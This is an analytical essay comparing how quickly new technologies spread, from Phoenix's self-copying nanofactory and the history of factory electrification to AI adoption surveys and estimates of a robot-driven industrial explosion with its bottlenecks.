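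The nanofactory would handle some errors well, because it has spare fabricators and can shut down a damaged one and leave the faulty block where it is. But Phoenix deliberately used few sensors and little feedback, because he wanted a machine that always did the same thing. Above the smallest stages there are no spare assembly lines, and he acknowledges that a single error in joining blocks at those stages would probably jam the factory. He expects such errors to be negligible because the blocks are rigid and their joints fit together in only one way, but something like a loose fragment in a joint might make them more common than he expects.

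Finally, selenite0 argued that the first machine able to copy itself would be an "existence proof, not a transformative device". It would copy itself slowly, and dedicated factories would make better products because they could use whatever materials suited the job and had years of experience. A useful self-copying factory would come later, after its makers had learned from the first machine.

Phoenix argued that the last step towards complete self-copying matters more than all the earlier ones. A machine that makes 99% of its own parts still needs someone to buy or make the other 1%, and each new copy has to wait for those parts. He claimed that closing this gap would cut the cost of each feature of a product at least a thousandfold, though he did not show how he got the figure. Even if he is right about the cost, he may be wrong about the date, because the saving depends on a machine that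 runs reliably without people to repair it, and selenite0 expected that reliability to take time.

### How short a test cycle could be

Both sides use software as their model. Kaehler concludes from it that even perfectly constructed things can need long debugging, while Phoenix and other supporters of molecular manufacturing give more weight to how quickly programmers can try again. The Foresight Institute chapter contrasts software with spaceflight, where trying a new idea can take years or even decades. Personal computer software came into existence and went through several commercial generations between the fixing of the Space Shuttle's design and the writing of the chapter. The chapter predicts that molecular devices will be more like software, since even early machines could build a complex object in hours.

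Phoenix told Rawstern that some people thought it would take decades to learn how to build actual products, and that he had shown they were probably wrong. His case rests partly on short test cycles and partly on simple, repeated parts. The nanofactory is "extremely repetitive", he writes in his paper, so controlling quadrillions of fabricators mostly means controlling one and repeating the instructions. He also thinks computer chips and programs, with their millions of transistors or instructions, are far more complex and harder to debug than almost any mechanical design would be.

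But building the next version is only one part of a test cycle. Programmers can often rebuild a program in minutes, yet they may spend weeks finding the cause of a difficult bug.

Phoenix suggests several ways to look for faults inside a product. Engineers could make joints that release on command, then split a product open along any layer of blocks and examine it with an electron microscope. They could fill the empty space in experimental versions with monitoring equipment. They could also make many copies and study the failures statistically, which few prototypes allow. These methods would help most once there was a factory of some size, because the first devices are too small to carry much monitoring equipment and engineers would have only a few copies to study.

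Some tests are also hard to shorten. If a bearing wears out after six months, engineers may have to run it for six months to find out, unless they can speed up the wear without changing its cause. Random failures can be studied faster by running many copies at once. Phoenix aims for a failure rate of 3% per factory per year. At that rate, engineers would wait about 33 years on average to see a failure with one factory, but only about four months with a hundred.

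### What debugging does to the forty days

Phoenix's sequence makes it possible to put numbers on the disagreement. Each device builds the next, so engineers have to get one working before they can test its successor. The total is therefore the fabrication time plus the time they spend debugging each device:

*total time = fabrication time + (number of devices that need debugging × debugging time for each)*

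The table keeps fabrication at 40 days and extends debugging to a month for each device. The last column shows what would happen if fabrication took no time.

| Devices that need debugging | Time for each | Total | Total with instant fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 day | 100 days | 60 days |
| 60 | 1 week | 15 months | 14 months |
| 60 | 1 month | 5 years and 1 month | 5 years |
| 10 | 1 month | 11 months | 10 months |

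If every device takes a month to debug, infinitely fast fabricators would shorten a five-year project by only about 2%, whereas halving the debugging time would save two and a half years. The number and length of test cycles determine how long the project takes, and fabrication speed matters mainly because it affects how soon engineers can try again.

A fault matters more when it stays hidden for several steps. Suppose the first production module has a fault that affects one fabricator in a billion and that the spares cannot handle. Engineers would probably not see it until 17 doublings later, when the factory had about a billion fabricators. If they then had to rebuild from the module, the fabrication alone would take 11 to 13 days, and a few such faults would add more than a month. Very fast fabricators would remove most of that delay.

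The last row of the table is closest to what Phoenix and Kaehler might both accept. Most of the sixty devices repeat an earlier design, so perhaps ten would cause trouble. A month for each of those allows for several failed attempts and some difficult diagnosis. Ten difficult devices would take five years only if each took about six months. The first few could take that long because engineers can barely see them, but six months seems long for the later ones.

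These totals end with one working nanofactory. Its products would need testing too, although different teams could debug different products at the same time. Kaehler's objection applies most strongly to products that depend on other new products, because their designers would have to wait for those other products to work before testing their own.

Eleven months is nearly four times the three months that Phoenix gave in 2003. He would still have called it sudden, since he wrote in his 2004 reply to selenite0 that "even a year is *not* enough time to make policy".

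## The case that users and institutions set the pace

Phoenix and Kaehler were arguing about how long engineers would take to get one nanofactory working. Many economists and historians of technology think that a later stage, adoption, usually takes longest. People have to find out what a new technology is good for, and then change their workplaces, skills and laws to use it. If that is right, a fabricator that copies itself in minutes would speed up production, which has seldom been the slowest stage.

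### How factories adopted the electric motor

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known case for this view in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. American offices were full of computers by then, but productivity was growing slowly. David pointed out that electricity had once been just as disappointing. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes his comparison of the two technologies, in which people in 1900 were about as many years from Edison's first power stations as David's readers were from the first microprocessor. In 1900, only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

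In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. At first, owners who bought an electric motor often used it to turn the same shafts. Others divided the shafting into sections and gave each its own motor, an arrangement called group drive. The machines stayed where they were, and the work changed little.

The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how this changed the whole factory. Without heavy overhead shafts, the building could be light and single-storey. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials moved faster and doubled back less. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest of the plant. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to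 Wires*, concludes that the extra output per worker and per unit of capital mattered more than the energy saved.

The shift to electric power in American factories took about forty years. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) dates Edison's first central power stations to 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors still provided well under half a percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. The electric share was about 5% in 1899, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital it used. In the 1920s the gap was more than 5% a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

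David adds that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it has passed 50% adoption. Some simple algebra shows why. Suppose the new method cuts costs by a fraction *s*, and a share *D* of production uses it. Average cost falls from 1 to 1 − *sD*, and productivity grows at this rate:

*growth = s × (yearly rise in D) / (1 − sD)*

If adoption follows a symmetrical S-shaped curve, *D* rises fastest at 50%. The denominator keeps shrinking after that, so growth peaks a little later, at 53% adoption if the method saves a fifth of costs and at 59% if it saves half. At 5% adoption, a method that halves costs adds about a seventh as much to growth as it does at the peak. The year 1900 was therefore too early to judge electric motors by productivity figures.

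Factory owners had good reasons to wait. Their old plants still worked, and it rarely paid to scrap them just to change the source of power. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new kind of factory, industry by industry. But some of the delay had little to do with users. Electricity was expensive, and its real price fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902. It fell by 10% a year between 1912 and 1920, after companies had built large power stations and regional grids, helped by political changes that largely freed them from regulation by individual towns. Higher wages also gave employers a much stronger reason to rebuild. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s industrial labour cost 50% to 70% more, relative to other prices, than ten years before.

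David's example shows that a factory can have electric motors for decades without getting much out of them. We can't tell from it how much of the forty years was due to users, because cheap power, expensive labour and better factory design all arrived at about the same time.

The comparison with computers held up fairly well. David estimates that computers took about 18 years to reach a share of business equipment services that electric motors had taken 25 years to reach in factory power. He also describes firms that bought personal computers and used them to imitate the simple terminals of their old mainframes, much as factories had used new electric motors to turn their old shafts. But he warns against using the electric motor to predict the computer's future, because that future depends on decisions that firms and governments have yet to make.

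### Thirteen technologies from prototype to widespread use

The electric motor is one case, and a writer who wanted a faster one could easily find it. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, measured thirteen technologies in the same way. They start the clock at the first laboratory test of a prototype anywhere in the world. They stop it when the number in use in an important early market reaches a fifth of its peak, or a fifth of the latest figure if use is still growing. For power stations they count generating capacity instead. This is close to the transition interval as defined here, and it took between 20 and 69 years, with a median of 32. These are eight of the thirteen, in years:

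| Technology and market | Prototype to first sales | First sales to widespread use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television (world) | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Cash machine (UK) | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Video recorder (UK) | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Mobile phone (US) | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| Nuclear power (France) | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Combined-cycle gas plant (UK) | 41 | 5 | 46 |
| Grid-connected solar panels (Germany) | 37 | 18 | 55 |
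| Car (US) | 23 | 46 | 69 |

Across all thirteen, each of the two stages has a median of 18 years, so about half of a typical transition had passed before an ordinary customer could buy the technology. The second stage doesn't depend only on users either, because it includes the years in which manufacturers built more factories and brought prices down. The figures are good evidence that transitions have taken decades, but they provide weaker support for the claim that users were the reason.

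Some differences between technologies suggest that users and institutions set the pace. Products that replaced a familiar one, such as the LCD television, took a median of 27 years, against 35.5 for products that created a new market. A replacement can use existing shops, sockets and habits. Bento and Wilson measured only the formative phase, which averaged 22 years, and also found that it was shorter for ready substitutes. Both comparisons use small groups, and Gross and colleagues point out that cash machines and video recorders were new products that took less than thirty years.

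The car took 69 years to reach widespread use, which surprised them. They chose 1954 as the end point because American households then had 53 million vehicles, about a fifth of the 258 million that households had in 2014. Much of the later growth came from a larger and richer population. The 1954 date therefore depends on growth that came afterwards, as do Bento and Wilson's later end points for the car.

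Countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, according to *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The lag was shorter for newer technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and gives an average of 41 years.

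These lags end when a technology arrives in a country, which may be long before most people there use it. To measure arrival and extent of use separately, economists plot each technology's use over time in each country. The curves have much the same shape and differ between countries mainly in two ways. A curve further to the right means a longer adoption lag, and a lower curve means less intensive use. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) applies this method to 25 technologies.

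*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013), an earlier version of that paper, reports that adoption lags in rich and poor countries have converged over the last two centuries. Poor countries now get new technologies with less delay than they used to, but they have fallen further behind in how much they use them.

### Sovacool's ten fast transitions

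In 2016 the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool challenged the belief that energy transitions must be slow. He listed ten that took 1 to 16 years, including nuclear power in France and better cooking stoves in rural China. Arnulf Grubler, Charlie Wilson and Gregory Nemet replied that he was comparing unlike things. As Gross and colleagues summarise the reply, most of the fast cases involved a new device that replaced an old one, a technology already tried in other markets, or one with obvious benefits for the buyer. Slow transitions need several technologies, new infrastructure and new institutions, and people may have to pay for them long before they see a benefit.

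French nuclear power shows how both sides can be right about the same technology. Sovacool counts it among transitions that took at most 16 years. Gross and colleagues count 39 years, starting in 1941, and France had no commercial reactor for the first 18 of them. Sovacool must have started counting much later, when the technology already worked and France had decided to build it.

British gas power stations are an even clearer case. Engineers had invented the combined-cycle plant, which uses the waste heat from a gas turbine to drive a second turbine, by 1949. Buyers in Japan and France had large ones by 1970. Britain got its first commercial plant in 1990, after a European restriction on burning gas for electricity had ended and the country had just opened its electricity market to competition. Widespread use took only five more years. Institutions held the technology back for at least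 fifteen years, and then a change in the rules let it spread faster than almost anything else in the sample.

Sovacool is right that adoption can take only a few years when the technology is mature and somebody with money or authority wants it. If engineers did finish debugging molecular manufacturing in a few months, users would not necessarily take thirty years to adopt it. But his cases start after other people have tested the technology, and the builders of the first nanofactory would have no earlier market to learn from.

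### Separate speed limits for AI

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI. They expect its large economic effects to take decades because separate limits slow invention, product development, adoption and diffusion. Narayanan's slides on their Knight First Amendment Institute essay give a speed limit for each stage.

Researchers slow down invention when they crowd into the same few approaches. The gap between what a model can do once and what it does reliably slows product development. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions. *Lab vs. Life*, a reply to the essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, quotes another of the essay's examples, a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of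 the cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

Adoption takes time because people have to learn how to use a product, and in dangerous work they also have to establish that it is safe. Diffusion depends on organisations and laws, which may hardly change for long periods. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan said he expects AI to change the whole idea of business software, but thinks this will take decades however the models develop.

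The four stages also affect each other. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn from use, so slow adoption will also slow invention. Second Thoughts illustrates this by comparing the program AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of practice against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which needed about twenty years because engineers had to test each stage on real roads. This part of the argument is strong for driving and medicine but much weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer and AI has improved very quickly without most firms using it.

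In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) corrected several misreadings of their essay. Some readers had become more sympathetic to it because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was a mistake, since they expect the effects to come slowly even if AI keeps improving rapidly. By the same reasoning, only evidence about how people use AI could refute their view, not an impressive new model.

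They also insist that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but that is weak evidence of how many use it, for how long and for what. Their best example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after the first of these came out, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. GPT-5 then began to choose the kind of model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply.

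That example also counts against them. Users had been slow to learn which model to pick, and OpenAI removed the need to learn it with one change to the product. Better design can cut some learning times to almost nothing. It would do less for a hospital that has to change its staffing, records and legal responsibilities before it can rely on an AI diagnosis.

The guide concedes that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. People who got the internet at home in the 1990s had usually waited several years for computers to become cheaper, and had practised at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. People now have to decide whether to adopt each new use of AI as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is why adoption feels so much faster than it is.

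Second Thoughts suggests two replies. One is that AI might adapt itself to the job. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI system could learn a firm's existing procedures, much as a new employee does. The other is that new firms, or countries with few rules, could adopt AI quickly and take business from those that hesitate, as Uber did when it ignored taxi laws.

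Both replies weaken the comparison with electricity. In David's account, factories were slow to electrify mainly because the old ones were still worth using, which doesn't hold back a new firm with no old factory. But a start-up can compete only where the law lets it in and customers trust it, and those conditions are most demanding in Narayanan and Kapoor's hardest cases, such as medicine.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but disputes that this would make AI similar to earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because a technology can spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it. The writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, places the most emphasis on AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the limits they describe lie outside the AI system, so a better design would not remove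 them. But they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens.

### How much people use AI at work

Gallup has asked large samples of American employees how often they use AI at work. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports the February 2026 results, and *Artificial Intelligence* (Gallup, 2026) reports the August results.

| Share of US employees | February 2026 | August 2026 |
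|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least a few times a year | 50% | 53% |
| Use it at least a few times a week | 28% | 32% |
| Use it daily | 13% | 16% |
| Say their organisation has integrated AI | 41% | 49% |

More than half of employees now use AI at work at least occasionally, but fewer than a third of them use it every day. Daily use is 44% in technology, 29% in finance, and between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries Gallup lists.

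Frequent use, however, is growing proportionally faster. The share of daily users rose by almost a quarter in six months, while the share of all users rose by 6%. Two surveys can support only a rough forecast. If daily use keeps rising by three percentage points every six months, it will reach half of employees in early 2032. If it keeps rising by the same proportion, it will reach half in 2029. Either date would be within ten years of the first mass-market chatbot in late 2022. That would be faster than most of the technologies that Gross and colleagues measured, but much slower than Phoenix's few months.

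Even daily use may change a job very little. In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI told Gallup that it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* (2026) adds that the benefits seem to come mostly in individual tasks. This pattern closely resembles the factory that bought a motor but kept its shafts. However, one would also expect it early in a fast transition, so the resemblance doesn't show how long the rest of the transition will take.

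About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau surveys reported by Fortune in December 2026. This is lower than Gallup's 53% partly because most businesses are small and each counts equally, whatever its size. In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. McKinsey's respondents can't be typical of American firms, since a larger share of them report a profit effect than the Census Bureau finds using AI. The lack of growth is more useful than the 37% figure itself, because AI use was rising over the same period.

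Whether generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer depends on what one counts. In the study based on the August 2024 survey, generative AI had reached 40% of American adults within two years, and Second Thoughts quotes the matching figure for personal computers, 20% after three years. But computers were expensive, and people who bought one probably used it often, whereas trying a chatbot is free. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may have spread more slowly than the computer if one counts hours of use, but they don't give the hours for computers, so this remains a guess.

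The same study estimated that AI had raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. That is a quarter of the estimated share of work hours that involved AI (0.5% to 3.5%), so the calculation assumes that people produce about 25% more in an hour of work with AI. At that rate, even using AI in half of all working hours would raise output per hour by only about 12.5%. To get much more, people would have to use AI for different work or reorganise the work around it. Factory owners did both with electric motors in the 1920s.

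People who expect a fast transition can point to the number of users, which shows that a technology can reach most of a workforce within four years when nobody has to build a factory for each new customer. Existing users also get each improvement almost at once, whereas a factory owner with an old motor had to buy a new one. People who expect a slow transition can point to the hours of use, the small number of transformed workplaces and the flat profit figures. Both groups describe the technology correctly. Which figure matters depends on the effect in question. A fraudster needs only access to a good model, but national productivity will rise only if millions of people work differently.

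### Where the historical record may mislead

Much of the evidence on transition speed comes from energy technologies, which are unusually slow to spread. A power station lasts for decades, so its owner has little reason to replace it early. In Gross and colleagues' sample, the four kinds of power station have a median transition time of 43 years, compared with 27 for the other nine products. The shorter figure is probably the better guide for software or for a machine that makes household goods.

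Gross and colleagues also chose only technologies that succeeded. The Segway and virtual reality headsets, which Second Thoughts lists among technologies that have more or less fizzled so far, have no date of widespread use to include. The median of 32 years therefore doesn't account for the chance that a new prototype never reaches widespread use. Recent products can seem to have become widespread sooner than they did, because if a market is still growing, a fifth of today's use is less than a fifth of the eventual peak. The 24 years listed for LED lights don't cover a completed transition, since LEDs were only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016.

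None of these technologies could build its own factories, so the years between first sales and widespread use include time spent waiting for production to grow and prices to fall. Many American families put off buying a car because they couldn't afford one, not only because they had to learn to drive. A nanofactory that could copy itself cheaply would remove most of that wait, and the historical figures don't show how long widespread adoption would still take.

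AI is the closest thing to a test of whether users and institutions set the pace, because a company can copy a model at almost no cost, although it still needs computers to run the copies. Occasional use spread very quickly, while heavy use has taken years. But the models were also improving during that time. An office that ignored AI in 2023 may have been slow to change, or it may have correctly judged the product too unreliable, in which case the delay counts as time spent debugging the technology.

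How much users would delay the spread of nanofactories depends on what the nanofactories made. Nobody would have to learn anything to use a shirt or a chair from one. New medical devices would need trials, trained doctors and probably new laws. Weapons are the hardest case for the view that users set the pace. Drexler feared that a state would build a decisive military force, and that state would need only its own soldiers to adopt the technology.

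## The case that automation will shorten every stage

People designed, tested, built and sold every technology in the historical record. If AI takes over most of that work, the time each stage took in the past may be a poor guide to how long it will take in future. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether automation could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. One argument it considers is that an AI workforce could expand much faster than a human one. Later writers have tried to estimate how quickly AI could develop new technologies and how quickly robots could build the factories to make them.

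### How much AI could speed up research

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the number of AI researchers at work could grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4%. They base this on the computing power available to run AI models, which grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability, which falls about tenfold a year. They expect AI to match all human researchers combined within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. Even in their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows another ten-million-fold over the following decade.

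A field with ten times as many researchers advances less than ten times as fast, because the easier discoveries run out and people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. After allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade.

Some experiments take a fixed time, no matter how many researchers there are. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, giving human drug trials as an example, but argue that AI systems could reuse old data, simulate some experiments and put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into choosing and designing the rest. They add that mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments, so progress across fields could average a century's worth in a decade even if medicine made no progress.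 To be cautious, they raise their estimate of the growth in effort needed to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten-million-fold.

But an average across all fields is little help in predicting when a particular technology will arrive, because fast progress in mathematics can raise the average without speeding up work on a nanofactory. Better-chosen experiments would reduce the number of tests engineers need, without shortening each one. That could still save years of debugging in a long sequence like Phoenix's, but it wouldn't speed up the test of a part that takes six months to wear out.

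So far, AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that AI has begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) In biology, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to millions of researcher-years of laboratory work. A chemist who uses one of those structures to design a drug still has to make the drug, and doctors still have to test it. The Oak Ridge system that manipulates single molecules carries out physical experiments, but it is a long way from developing a product.

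Software research can also speed itself up. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation with full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere. Growth in the model became infinite within six years, because discoveries in one field helped research in others and higher output funded more research. Real output would reach physical limits long before growth became infinite, so how fast factories and machines can be built needs a separate estimate.

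### From directed workers to robot factories

A company that has trained a capable AI system can run millions of copies of it at once. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) point out in *The Industrial Explosion* that the company would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design. They estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, and that of robot technology every one to four years. They therefore expect an "industrial explosion", meaning rapid, accelerating growth in physical production, to begin after the rapid growth in AI research and to be slower at first.

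Before robots are good enough, AI could direct human workers. It could monitor them through phone cameras and microphones, advise each one in real time and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that more productive workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double it again. They multiply these gains and round down to get about ten times today's physical output. The factors probably overlap, since a firm is well run partly because its workers are productive. Many people would also object to such close monitoring.

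Robots would then take over the physical work, including making robots. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the network could produce everything in it, though no single robot would copy itself.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long this network would initially take to double. In 2022, American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, manufacturing could reproduce its whole stock in about two years. That estimate is optimistic in one respect, because wages absorb roughly half the cost of production. But automated factories could run day and night, and AI management might make them two to four times as productive. They conclude that the first doubling would take a year or less.

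Their other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that works three times the hours at twice the pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. However, the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory, because the owner expects to use the factory for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, their makers have to build a whole new set of factories every year. This raises the estimate to between one and two years, and removing the wages of human engineers and managers brings it back to about one.

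Both estimates use very rough multipliers, and Davidson and Hadshar present the work as a rough research note. At one point they say the first doublings would take about a year, and at another they say a few years.

### The arithmetic of doubling

A production system that keeps doubling at a steady pace grows according to this formula, in which *d* is the doubling time:

*capacity after time t = starting capacity × 2^(t/d)*

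Ten doublings multiply capacity by about a thousand. The number of robots in the world last doubled in six years, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Yearly robot production doubles faster, about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. The table shows what these rates would mean if they continued.

| Doubling time | Example | Time to grow a thousandfold |
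|---|---|---|
| 6 years | World's stock of robots, latest doubling | 60 years |
| 3 years | Yearly robot production, average of all kinds | 30 years |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar's first robot factories | 10 years |
| 1 week | Near their upper limit | 10 weeks |

Davidson and Hadshar expect the pace to increase, because products usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. They estimate from the records of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before robots became twice as easy to make. The doubling time would then halve.

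Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and this doubling time halves after every three doublings, Davidson and Hadshar's figure for the economy as a whole. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months. After about six years and 18 doublings, there are 260,000 times as many robots, and the doubling time is less than a week. If the doubling time halves after every five doublings instead, it takes about ten years to fall that far, and the number of robots grows a billionfold. Nobody has reliable cost records for robots over such a range, and Davidson and Hadshar warn that any kind of machinery that gets cheaper more slowly could hold back the rest.

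### What industry could do without workers

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses much more detailed data. It combines the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other with figures for the equipment each industry owns and how fast that equipment wears out. Binder then calculates the fastest rate at which 398 industries could grow together if robots and computers did all the work.

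The calculation is easiest to follow for an imaginary economy with a single product that serves as both material and machinery. Its maximum growth rate is:

*g = (1 − a) / k − w*

Here *a* is the share of output used up as materials, *k* is the equipment needed for each unit of yearly output, and *w* is the share of equipment that wears out each year. Suppose half of output goes on materials, each dollar of yearly output needs 70 cents of equipment, and a tenth of the equipment wears out every year. Then *g* is about 0.61 a year, and the doubling time, 0.69 divided by *g*, is a little over thirteen months. Labour is not in the formula because machines do the work.

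The next table gives Binder's results for the real industries, as doubling times in years. Each row adds a correction to the row above.

| Correction | Plants run as they are today | Plants staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
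| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. Yet robots matter less here than one might expect, because robot making would be only 1.4% of the fastest-growing economy, compared with about 20% for construction and 17% for machinery. Binder's essay concludes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference to growth, but in the series' tables such an increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years with plants run as they are today.

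Binder's figures also cast doubt on the tenfold gain from directing human workers. Running every American plant every hour of the week would only about double the output of existing equipment. To get ten times the output, AI managers would need far more equipment as well as better workers.

The yearly doubling also applies only once industry has the right mix of factories. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. From that starting point, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. Over the same few years, robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions a year.

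All of this assumes that AI and robots can already do every job, so design and debugging are finished before the timing begins, as they are in Phoenix's forty days. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) similarly objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That objection is fair, but if the assumption holds, Binder has good evidence that building factories could take up a much smaller share of the transition than it used to.

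### Faster and smaller machines

Today's factories suit an economy in which labour is expensive and machines last for decades. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines what would change if neither were true. Firms could do without offices and build cheap equipment that wore out quickly, since a machine that lasts thirty years has little extra value in an economy that doubles every year. They could also go back to older methods. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern one but used less machinery per tonne of steel, so it would be the better choice if cheap robots could do the work. Binder estimates that such changes would reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months without any new technology.

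Making the machines smaller might reduce the doubling time further. A reader of the series had estimated that a machine shop could make another machine shop in about a year. The reader argued that most industrial processes, except for ovens and electric motors, run about five times faster at a fifth of the size. With this and a few other changes, the estimate fell to five weeks. A shop one-fifth as long, wide and high has only 1/125 of the mass, but seven doublings would make up the difference in 35 weeks. The small machines could then start building large ones.

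Davidson and Hadshar consider the extreme case of this idea, machines that build with atoms, much like Phoenix's nanofactory. They estimate how fast such machines could multiply from how fast animals do. In good conditions, a fruit fly population can double in about a day and a rat population in about six weeks, so they suggest that the machines could at best double in days or weeks. The comparison is optimistic, because flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made and produce nothing except more flies and rats.

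### Waiting for one part

Phoenix's point that a machine has to wait for any part it cannot make itself also applies to robot factories. If a factory assembles robots and buys one kind of part from outside, its output follows a simple rule:

*robots per year = the smaller of assembly capacity and (outside parts per year ÷ parts per robot)*

High-precision reducers, the compact gearboxes in a robot's joints, are currently the main example of a component that could limit robot production. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of reducers would limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Four-legged robots would reach a similar limit at about 750,000 a year. Epoch AI expects both limits to rise as suppliers expand, and finds that most other components are not holding production back.

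Suppose an automated factory could make every part of a humanoid robot except the reducers, and could double its output every week. Starting from 17,000 robots a year, it would reach the limit of the reducer supply in five weeks. After that, its output could grow only as fast as that supply. If reducer makers doubled their output every three years, the next tenfold increase in robots would take ten years, however fast the factory could assemble them.

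A supplier with plenty of capacity can still slow a factory down by delivering late. Binder's third part describes a simple economy in which new equipment starts work only after a delay *T*. If *k* is the growth rate without the delay, the actual rate *g* satisfies:

*g = k × e^(−gT)*

With no delay and a doubling time of one week, *k* is about 36 a year. A one-year delay lengthens the doubling time to about 14 weeks. If the machines worked ten times as fast but the delay stayed the same, the doubling time would fall only to about eight weeks.

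If advanced chips are the missing part, making them in-house would be a huge undertaking. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chip plants, or the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, would hold everything else back. Binder replied that chip making needs only a small share of the total equipment, and that firms could make up for long waits by building more plants at once. He also conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of his larger industries. That is a serious weakness here, because an industry-wide average can look healthy while one essential machine is years away.

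### Mines, permits and human choices

Binder's data suggest that scarcer metals would not slow growth much. As miners use up the best deposits, extracting copper and nickel might take two or three times as much equipment per tonne, but he estimates that across all metals this would add only about eight days to a doubling time of roughly ten and a half months. Oil is harder to replace. Building four times today's stock of factories and equipment would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, the doubling time rises to about 18 months. One reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough, and Binder agreed, so even 18 months is optimistic.

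Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Permits get less attention, and Binder's fastest construction times exclude regulatory approval. A firm that waits for a permit before it buys anything has little money tied up, and it can apply early if it knows what it will want to build. Applying early is easier for the fiftieth copy of a solar farm than for the first factory of a new kind.

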